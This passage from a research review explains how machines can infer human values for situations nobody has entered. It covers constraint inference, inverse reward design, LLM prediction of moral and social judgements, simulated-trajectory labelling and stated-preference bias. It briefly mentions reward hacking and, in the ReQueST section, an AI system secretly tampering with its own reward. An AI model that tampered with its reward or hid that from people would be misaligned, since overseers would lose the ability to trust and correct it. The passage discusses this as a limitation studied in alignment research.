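Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's approach, and a later version uses neural networks to handle continuous situations and actions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, by McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), allows for chance outcomes and estimates people's tolerance for risk together with the prohibitions. This extension suits a courier who would never choose a flooded tunnel but accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of encountering one.

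Many of these methods learn by letting a program try out its own behaviour, which can be dangerous before it has learned what is forbidden. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) avoids this by using only safe demonstrations and assuming that the demonstrators chose optimally. The assumed reward then matters more, because there are no failures to check it against.

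The fact that nobody visits a place is evidence that it is unsafe only if the reward would otherwise have made a visit worthwhile. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if no expert visited some places, it is reasonable to infer that they must be unsafe, but that inference depends on this condition. Nobody at the depot drives to work through the next town because it is out of their way, so their avoiding it is no evidence of danger there.

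### Prohibitions, penalties and new surroundings

A prohibition and a large enough penalty can explain the same behaviour but lead a machine to act differently in other situations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert who could earn 10 on the shortest path but always takes another path for 9. The shortest path might be forbidden, or something on it might carry a penalty of, say, 1.5, making it worth 8.5. If the other path's reward later falls to 8, a machine that learned the penalty will take the shortest path, while a machine that learned the prohibition will still avoid it.

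The expert's behaviour shows only that the loss is at least 1. Treating the loss as infinite is the safer mistake if the shortest path leads past a cliff, but it could be the worse mistake if that path is the only way to a hospital and the expert merely disliked the traffic.

Known rules can also hide information about rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example that matches the courier's two roads. One option is worth 2 more than the other, so a noisy chooser would pick it 88% of the time. But a rule caps its share at 75%, so the person picks it exactly 75% of the time.

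Because of the cap, an analyst can conclude only that the gap in value is at least 1.1, the logarithm of 75 / 25, since a person with a gap of 2 or 200 would also stop at 75%. An analyst who didn't know about the cap would conclude that the gap is exactly 1.1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that whenever a limit actually restricts behaviour, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour can grow beyond the usual one free number per situation.

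In an experiment on a grid of 36 squares, researchers limited how much time an agent could spend in two areas, inferred its rewards, and then lifted the limits. They measured how far an agent following the inferred rewards would fall short of the best possible agent's score per step. The best squares gave a reward of 0.5 per step, and the score also included a bonus for varied behaviour, so the shortfall could exceed 0.5. When the inference ignored the limits, the shortfall was 0.29 or 0.59, depending on which reward functions the researchers allowed. When it took the limits into account, the shortfall was below 0.002.

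### Effort that is already visible

The results of people's choices can be visible even when nobody has recorded the choices. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room with a vase in the middle. Its owner, Alice, asks it to go to a door on the other side and forgets to mention the vase. People have been walking through the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so Alice has probably been taking care not to break it.

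Their algorithm considers how Alice could have behaved before the robot arrived, and searches for the reward function under which her behaviour would have been most likely to leave the room in its present state. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times. If she didn't care about the vase, and so had a 50% chance of walking into it on each trip, the probability of it surviving all 20 would be about one in a million. Its survival is much more likely if she does care about it.

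Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that the evidence of people's preferences comes from their effort. A vase becomes dusty whether or not Alice wants it to, so the dust is weak evidence of her preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. If people could have reached their goal by either route, the carpet is clean because they chose to stay off it.

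Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated rooms. Their robot avoided the vase, and in another room, after observing apples in a basket, it picked more without being told to. They compared it with a robot built only to keep everything as it was. That robot also avoided the vase, but it never picked apples, and it broke a moving toy train to stop it from changing position.

These tests relied on the robot having an exact model of its simulated world and a list of relevant features that the researchers wrote by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot using it.

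Visible effort to prevent someone from being trapped in the tunnel can also put a price on that outcome. Suppose the city spends 500,000 a year on a flood barrier that prevents one driver from being trapped every ten years. If the city knows this and has no other reason for the barrier, it values preventing each case at 5 million or more. The courier may value it differently.

The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would take. The robot inferred almost nothing about the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal. If Alice didn't care about the vase and only one in 1,000 of her trips passed that way, it would still have a 98% chance of surviving 20 trips. Shah and colleagues point out that the problem is less severe when the robot doesn't know where Alice started, because she might have set out from somewhere near the vase. But if no courier has any reason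 to visit a tunnel on the far side of the city, a lack of tyre tracks there would be equally likely whether couriers dreaded the tunnel or had never heard of it.

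## Extending known values to new situations through shared features

An analyst can't learn the value of some situations from anyone's choices or effort, and has to estimate it from the features they share with other situations. Nobody has seen the courier drive through the tunnel, but the courier has driven on dark streets, noisy streets and wet streets. Most methods of predicting the value of an unseen situation assume that it consists of features like these, whose values the analyst can learn from other situations.

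### Reward as a weighted sum

The simplest version of this assumption treats reward as a sum:

reward = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + wₙ × fₙ

Each f is a feature, such as minutes of driving or patches of rough road. Each w is a weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds or takes away. The same sum can describe the value of a whole trip, so the analyst can estimate the value of a tunnel trip without any on record. If each minute of driving lowers the value for the courier by 0.5 and each rough patch lowers it by 1, a tunnel that saves six minutes over the main road but has two more rough patches should be worth 10 + 3 − 2 = 11.

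A feature's weight can be determined from the data only if the feature varied independently of the others. Suppose some of the courier's routes pass under railway bridges, which are all dark and noisy, and each bridge lowers a route's value by 4. The weights on darkness and noise must then add up to −4, but many pairs of weights satisfy this.

| Weight on darkness | Weight on noise | Effect of a dark, noisy bridge | Predicted effect of a dark, quiet tunnel |
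|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 | +3 |

More trips under the same bridges would make the estimate of −4 more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from darkness and how much from noise. Adding a single street that is dark and quiet would separate the two. Features that nearly always occur together cause almost as much trouble. In an ordinary regression on two features with a correlation of 0.99, estimating a weight takes about 50 times as much data as it would take to reach the same precision with uncorrelated features. Datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers have the same problem when, for example, the more accurate answers are also the longer ones.

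A feature's weight can't be identified if the feature never varied, and an estimate based on only a little variation can mislead. Suppose the courier has driven through water up to ten centimetres deep, with a loss of 1 at that depth. A weighted sum extrapolates linearly, so it predicts a loss of 15 for water a metre and a half deep. In the earlier example, the courier's choices on flood days implied a loss of about 1,500.

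### Harms that arise only in combination

Adding up the values of separate features can also give the wrong answer when every weight is correct. Suppose darkness lowers a route's value to the courier by 2 and shallow water lowers it by 1. In a tunnel that is both dark and wet, the driver can't see where the shallow water becomes deep. This creates a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,500, which the total of 3 leaves out.

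| | Dry | Shallow water |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | 10 | 9 |
| Dark | 8 | Predicted 7, actual −143 |

The analyst could add a feature that equals 1 only when a street is both dark and wet. But that feature is 0 on every route in the log, so the log doesn't determine its weight either. The number of such features also grows quickly, since 20 yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and about a million full combinations. People tend to avoid the dangerous combinations, so the sum is likely to be most wrong for the combinations missing from the data.

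Adding up the values of separate features can predict judgments well overall and still get some combinations wrong. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten language models judge which of two people was morally better, and used the answers to rate 229 single acts and then 160 imaginary people who had each done two of them. Adding the ratings of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people. But in every model, someone who had done one extremely good act and one slightly bad one ranked above someone who had done two slightly good acts, even though the sums were nearly equal.

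Zhang and colleagues also review older studies in which human judgement departs from addition in a different way. People judge someone who has done both good and bad things mainly by the worst deed, and good deeds only partly make up for it. The models may therefore combine acts by a different rule from people. On five comparisons between the two kinds of profile, all ten models favoured the same person, while 25 human participants were divided.

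### Values as means to other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes predicting how a person would value a new situation from its consequences. For example, De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin and has never seen the cousin react to a scorpion, but is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have one in the bedroom tonight. That confidence comes from the thought that a scorpion threatens health, which the cousin presumably values.

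The argument is that people value many outcomes as means to other outcomes, just as they choose actions as means to what they want. An observer who knows someone's ends, and what that person believes about cause and effect, can therefore work out the value of a means that the person has never encountered. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here V(o) is the total value of outcome o, r(o) is how much the person values it for its own sake, and each x is another outcome that o makes more or less likely. The impact is the difference that o makes to expected value through x. In its simple form it reduces to:

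Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam, the woman in the vaccination example, considers having the flu 50 units worse than not having it, and believes that a vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −50 × −0.06 = 3. If the unpleasantness of the injection itself has a value of −1, being vaccinated is worth 2 to her. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −1.

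The formula works well when a situation matters only because of outcomes whose values are already known. Suppose the courier's choices on other streets show that ruined parcels are a loss of 200 and a ruined van is a loss of 800. If a flooded tunnel would ruin the parcels nine times out of ten and the van half the time, the expected loss from entering it is 180 + 400 = 580. This estimate uses none of the courier's flood-day choices, and it supports the earlier conclusion that a machine should stay at home if both roads close on a flood day.

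But the flood-day choices implied a loss of about 1,500, so this calculation leaves 920 unexplained. The rest might be a fear of drowning, which was never a risk on the two roads and which the value of the van and the parcels can't reveal. The analyst could count the fear as part of r(o), but r(o) can be any number, so the formula fits any value of the tunnel until someone assumes a value for r(o). Assuming that r(o) is close to zero is reasonable for a scorpion but not for a camera in someone's living room, which people may object to even if nobody ever misuses the footage.

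Predicting how bad an outcome is for someone is much harder than predicting whether it is bad at all, because the severity depends on how much they care about each of their goals and on what they believe. Almost anyone can guess that the cousin doesn't want the scorpion, but not whether the cousin would pay 10 euros or 10,000 to have it removed. Someone who thinks one sting in ten is fatal has a thousand times as much reason to fear dying from a sting as someone who thinks one in ten thousand is.

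To weigh ends against each other, the analyst must put them all on one scale, which can be learned only from choices where several of them are at stake. Two people may both value health and freedom but disagree about whether to accept a quarantine because they weigh the two differently. The formula also adds up the impacts, so it misses harms that arise only in combination. For example, a lost phone and a stalled van are each a nuisance, but together they can be fatal in rising water.

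De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless. The formula correctly predicts that this person wants cigarettes, but doesn't settle whether a machine should provide them.

The scorpion example is also weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. People have reacted to scorpions many times, so a simple statistical rule about people in general would make the same prediction about the cousin. De Font-Reaulx replies that statistics can't help with unprecedented outcomes, such as new kinds of catastrophe, while instrumental reasoning still shows that people would not want them. This reply is convincing about whether people want a catastrophe, but it doesn't establish how much they would give up to make one slightly less likely.

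The opposing view, which de Font-Reaulx describes as widespread in AI safety research, is that human values are too complex to derive from a few principles. People care about fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have nothing obvious in common. De Font-Reaulx calls this view false. But many people who want tigers to survive never expect to see or benefit from one, so it is hard to say what the tiger's survival is a means to. Each value of this kind needs its own r(o), which cannot be inferred from other values.

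*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) describes values as mainly learned concepts, shaped by culture and personal history, with some influence from basic rewards. On this account, someone's reaction to a new situation depends on which concept they apply to it. A person might think of a robot crushed in the tunnel as broken equipment or as something closer to a death, even though the physical consequences are the same.

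Both views are partly right. Instrumental reasoning probably explains most of the courier's dislike of a flooded tunnel, but much less of a taste for tigers. The views also require different information. The instrumental view needs a list of basic ends and an accurate model of cause and effect, while the other needs a broad record of how a culture talks about things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for richer models that separate enduring values from fleeting preferences, so that machines can apply the values in new domains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also questions whether preferences adequately represent human values.

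### Treating a stated reward as evidence

When a designer writes a reward function by hand, a machine that follows it literally will treat anything the designer forgot as harmless or give it an arbitrary value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot for lawns and dirt paths. The engineer rewards the robot for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, but never thinks of lava. The robot later comes across lava and drives into it.

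They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the surroundings the designer had in mind. The robot first works out how it would behave in those surroundings if it followed the written reward. It then considers many candidates for the true reward, and scores that behaviour under each of them. The key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good results by their own true standards:

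P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by following the written one)

The number β measures how good the designer is at this task. The formula is the same noisy choice rule as before, but the designer chooses among reward functions instead of roads. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with its prior beliefs about the true reward.

Suppose the designer is programming a delivery van, and the van's program starts with 50/50 odds that water is harmless or that it lowers a route's score by 5. If the test streets were all dry, each route has the same score under either possibility. The written reward is then no evidence about water, and the odds stay at 50/50.

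Now suppose one test street had a puddle. The designer could have written a reward that sent the van through it, earning 10 minus any penalty for water, or one that sent the van around it, earning 9. The designer chose the first. With β at 1, the designer would make that choice with probability 73% if water is harmless and 1.8% if the penalty is 5, so the van should now be 98% sure that water is harmless. The designer's failure to mention water is informative only if the test included water.

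The exact calculation requires comparing the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, which is usually infeasible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations. One of them applies inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, as if someone had demonstrated that behaviour to the robot. The better the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards, the more of these imagined demonstrations the method uses.

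"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the easiest version, the robot could recognise lava directly. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one mistook lava for grass and the other mistook lava for the target.

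In the most realistic versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The designer's reward gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one of these versions, the researchers used 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains to fit a formula that turned measurements into rewards.

Robots that combined the method with a cautious planner ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could easily label a lava square as the target.

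The robot in these experiments avoids lava because it learns that the written reward doesn't show whether lava is good or bad, not because it learns that lava is bad. It would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. Its beliefs about lava stay the same as its prior, which reasoning about consequences could improve. A robot that knew that lava destroys robots and that designers want their robots intact would not start out treating lava as equally likely to be good or bad.

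The method is also limited to preferences that a weighted sum of features can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants.

They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the most important next step. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took that step and allowed the true reward to come from a different family of functions than the written one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined these questions with cautious planning. Recent work on language models still cites the original idea, including *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a Bayesian framework for verifying models' objectives, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

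### Language models as predictors of human judgement

If values depend heavily on culture, a language model trained on a large share of what people have written might predict them well, and for everyday situations it does. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 scenarios, each combining one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 places, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans rated how appropriate some of these were, and GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. In a second study, GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of participants.

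Many of these judgements depend on the combination of behaviour and place, as running is fine in a park but not in church. The models therefore did more than add up separate values for each. They also made errors, which different models tended to share. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, but the participants' average was 6.4. The comparison with individuals also favoured them, because the models had to predict an average while participants gave their own ratings. The study extended a similar one from 1974 and used situations that people often write about, so the scenarios were hardly new.

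In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, so that it looked similar but meant something else. They had 374 people rate either the old versions or the new ones. The correlation between the average human ratings and those of four models was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the old versions, and between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new ones.

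| Scenario, rated from −4 (unethical) to 4 (ethical) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

Sampling error can't explain this, because roughly 190 people rated each version. One of the models, Centaur, was further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, but did no better than the model it started from. All four models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, which may well respond differently to wrongful and rightful convictions. The results are therefore stronger evidence that high scores on familiar scenarios can hide such failures than that current models still fail this way.

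Models also seem to have more trouble with combinations than with single factors. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are also harder to reproduce with human participants, so the gap may not be due entirely to the model.

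Human judgements about combinations of actions and contexts can help. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 101 people on 300 scenarios, in which six kinds of action occurred in different contexts. A system that learned from these judgements which contexts matter agreed with the majority about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as a language model alone.

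Language models also have trouble with correlated features. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, showed nine models examples of a user's choices that always paired a moral value with a superficial style. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. They then swapped the styles and asked which assistant the user would choose. The models followed the value only 30% of the time, and did no better with 40 examples than with 5.

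The user's choices in this test fit a preference for the value and a preference for the style equally well, so they don't determine the right answer. The 30% therefore measures what the models assume when the examples are ambiguous. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. But when they explicitly told the models to follow it, the rate rose only to 33%, so ambiguity can't fully explain the low rate.

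A model can also match people's verdicts for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models broadly reproduced certain human judgements about people who disclosed information, but rated the disclosers' motives as more prosocial and less hostile than human raters did. Someone who relies on a model's account of motives or ends to judge a new case could therefore reach the wrong verdict, even if the model's verdicts on the old cases were accurate.

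### When the model has already read people's opinions

Suppose a model correctly predicts that couriers would hate to be in a flooded tunnel. It might have combined the values of darkness and water, reasoned from the likely consequences, or learned from hundreds of accounts by people caught in floods, and we can't tell which from the correct answer alone. The method hardly matters if the only aim is to value the tunnel, because repeating what people have written is an easy way of consulting them. But it becomes important if someone takes the result as evidence that the model can also value a situation nobody has written about.

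Researchers often deal with this by testing models on results published after the models' training data ends. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4 simulate the responses. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies that were not public when its training data ended. In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation between predicted and real effects of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished studies.

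This shows that GPT-4 wasn't simply recalling the results, but the questions may still have been familiar, since a new survey experiment can be about opinions people have expressed online for decades. GPT-4 was also better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Bickley, an economist who commented on the study, notes that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real size. In the tunnel example, a model with this weakness could correctly rank a flood as worse than a traffic jam without correctly estimating how much worse.

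The amount of information a language model has about people also varies greatly between topics. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures it by the number of human records an ordinary statistical model would need in order to predict equally well. In an American household survey, this number was about 20 for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. Nobody can calculate it for behavior in a situation that no one has entered, because there are no records to compare with.

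Results have been worse when researchers have tested truly unfamiliar conditions. In 2024, Lehr and colleagues found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) studied methods that use language models to predict behaviour from descriptions of experiments. The predictions sometimes reversed the true relationship under new experimental conditions, and standard validation techniques did not reveal the problem.

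Most of these tests concern averages, but the courier may be unusual. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient can no longer say which treatment they want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends a proposal to train a language model on the patient's own data, partly to answer the objection that predictions from population data ignore the individual's reasons. The patient can't confirm the prediction, so its accuracy would have to be inferred from patients who can still answer.

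A more convincing test would use situations that are new to people as well as to the model, and collect human judgements only after the model's training data ends. But people would still be judging situations they had not been in. If every courier at the depot wrongly believes the tunnel still floods on half of all mornings, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

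## Asking people to judge situations they have not entered

An analyst who wants to know how bad a flooded tunnel would be for the courier could describe one and ask. This gets around the empty log because the analyst, not the courier, now chooses which situations are judged. Even a situation that nobody would enter has some chance of appearing in the data, so positivity holds again.

However, the courier is judging an imagined flood, so the answer gives the tunnel's value only if they picture the right event, predict correctly how it would affect them, and report that prediction on the scale the analyst has in mind. Suppose 1,000 couriers answer, each with an independent error of about 500. Their average will typically be off by only about 16. But if they all picture water half as deep as it really gets, that shared mistake will shift the average by the same amount however many of them answer.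 Asking replaces missing data with a measurement that may be wrong, which is usually an improvement because an analyst can check a measurement.

### Labelling simulated behaviour

A verbal description leaves much to the imagination, so robotics researchers often show people simulated behaviour instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. A program first learns a model of the surroundings, meaning where an episode might start and where each action leads. This requires records of movement but no judgements about it. The program then uses the model to invent trajectories, which are short sequences of situations and actions, with four different aims:

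- **Uncertainty.** The program trains several copies of the reward model from different random starting points and looks for trajectories on which they disagree.
- **High predicted reward.** These trajectories expose situations that the reward model wrongly likes, such as a flooded tunnel that it values at 11.
- **Low predicted reward.** These add examples of unsafe situations, which ordinary behaviour rarely provides.
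- **Novelty.** These differ as much as possible from the trajectories that already have labels.

For each aim, the program searches for the trajectory that maximises:

score for the aim + λ × log-probability of the trajectory under the model of the surroundings

A high λ keeps the trajectories realistic, while a low λ allows stranger ones that may be more informative. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program retrains the reward model on these labels, generates new trajectories, and repeats the process until the person is satisfied with the reward model. A planner acts in the real environment only after this process ends.

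In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, and in the final test it started in the opposite corner, near the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only on trajectories that the agent had travelled in training. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly without the agent visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap.

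The invented trajectories also exposed an error that would have been dangerous. The first labelled examples were neutral near the start and good at the goal, which was further up and to the right. From these, the reward model extrapolated that going past the goal in the same direction would also be good. The trajectories with high predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner, and labelling them "neutral" corrected the error.

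The conditions were very favourable. Reddy and colleagues simulated the users, who made no errors because they labelled everything according to the true reward function. The researchers also wrote the navigation task's dynamics by hand and set λ to 0, so the program could place the agent in the trap even if the agent could not have got there. In a second task, a car-racing game, the program had to learn the dynamics from random driving. For the courier, random driving would mean sending vans into the tunnel. Realistic trajectories worked best in the racing game, where unrealistic ones could be hard to interpret. When the navigation agent started the final test from the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes did worse.

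Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the test with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so the program could learn how it worked. Contractors then watched invented clips and drew a curve for each one, rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. The rating took only ten hours, with one contractor in each of two rounds.

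Over the whole process, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The resulting agent was no less safe when the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, so it could learn to avoid the edge without data on what lay beyond it. However, it collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

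These labels show that people can communicate a danger through a simulator, but not that they can judge how bad something is. That is because the researchers had told the contractors to draw the curve according to the distance to the nearest apple, and to make it negative near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method benefits from nearly unsafe situations, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor passes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. The method also fails if people can't recognise the danger, as might happen if an AI system tampered with its own reward without anyone noticing.

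In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let a person drive inside the learned simulator and deliberately visit unsafe situations. In the same racing game, ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing to generate one 50-step clip, while the person produced all the necessary material in five minutes, and it was more varied.

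The person then compared pairs of clips and said whether each clip was safe. A preference for the only safe clip counted as certain, with a label of 1, while a preference between two safe clips was labelled 0.75. After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, the car slowed down on bends and left the road less often than a car trained on preferences alone, but it scored fewer points. The method still worked when 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips were answered at random, but it failed once more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

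The simulator also needs training data, and Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier. A simulator trained only on dry roads might show the van emerging from the flood undamaged, and the courier's label would then fit the video but not what would really happen. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) addresses this kind of insensitivity to failure in robot simulators. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows people generated videos of actions a robot never took and has them label visible defects, such as objects that change inconsistently or contact that looks physically implausible. It then uses these labels to improve the simulator. People can spot a van passing through a wall, but they might not notice water rising at half its true speed.

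### What people say they would pay

Even if a simulation is accurate, people may answer differently when their answers have no consequences. Economists call the gap between stated and real values hypothetical bias. They usually measure it by asking people what they would pay for something and comparing the answers with what people pay when the offer is real.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons of stated and real values from 28 studies. The median stated value was 1.35 times the real one, but the mean was 2.60 times, because in a few cases people overstated by a factor of up to 25. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, reviewed 159 comparisons from 50 papers. Stated values were 3.2 times real ones on average, and a pooled estimate of the ratio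 was 1.79. They warn that many of the studies changed more than whether the payment was real, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences in design. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports that people overstate by a factor of about two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies.

Suppose the courier says they would give up 3 units of value to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of being swept into the flooded tunnel. Taken literally, this implies a loss of 3,000. Dividing by 1.35 gives about 2,200, and dividing by 3.2 gives about 940. The courier's real choices on flood days put the loss between 1,000 and 2,000, so the stated value would be useful but imprecise.

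A fixed correction is risky because the bias depends on the amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who say they would pay $10 would pay about that much, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half of what they say. The largest stated value in their data was $301. Nobody knows what the ratio would be for a disaster, and measuring it would require a real disaster.

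Researchers have tried to reduce the bias in the survey itself. A popular method, cheap talk, warns people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, looked closely at twelve studies of its effectiveness and found that only three clearly supported it. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, perhaps because a choice makes the alternatives explicit. Economists also favour a single yes-or-no vote in which everyone must pay if the proposal passes. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that voters are thought to have an incentive to answer honestly, provided they believe the survey will affect the decision. But each person gives only one yes or no, so the estimates can be imprecise.

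The dispute is sharpest where there is no behaviour to compare people's answers with. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state used a survey method called contingent valuation to estimate the loss, in dollars, to Americans who would never visit the coast. Their estimate was about $2.8 billion. Critics replied that people answering such surveys express general goodwill rather than how much they value the thing described. In a study by William Desvousges and others, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

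Defenders of the method blamed the survey's design, which had also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so respondents might reasonably have treated them as similar. In 1993, a US government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages. It required, among other things, that answers vary with the scale of the harm. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman remained unconvinced, and in 2012 Hausman called the method hopeless.

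The bird result is a serious warning to anyone who wants to know how much worse one avoided situation is than another. Respondents could sincerely want to prevent both harms and still give answers that contain almost no information about the harms' relative size. But answers in some surveys do respond to scale, so the result is a reason to test for this.

### How people feel once they are there

Someone who answers sincerely may still be wrong about how they would feel. Researchers can check such predictions by studying illness and disability, which almost everyone tries to avoid but some people experience anyway.

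In a famous 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the previous year and compared them with 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, and the comparison group at 3.82. Most people would probably have expected a larger gap, but the study didn't ask anyone for a prediction, and it interviewed each person only once.

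In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues used a better design, giving handheld computers to 49 patients with kidney failure and 49 similar healthy people. The patients needed dialysis, which usually means several hours connected to a machine three times a week. For a week, the computers prompted everyone at random moments to report their mood. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were in a worse mood than the healthy group, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis predicted they would be much less happy.

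People seem to neglect their own ability to adapt and to focus on what would change, forgetting how much of the day would stay the same. Another possible explanation is that patients adjust how they use the rating scale, so that an "average" mood means something different to them. Moment-by-moment reports reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

People do not adapt to everything. A 2007 study by Richard Lucas used large German and British surveys to track people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed British data and found that people recovered about 50% of the loss after moderate disability and 30% after severe disability. People may therefore overestimate,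 on average, how unhappy a condition would make them, but no single correction would suit every condition.

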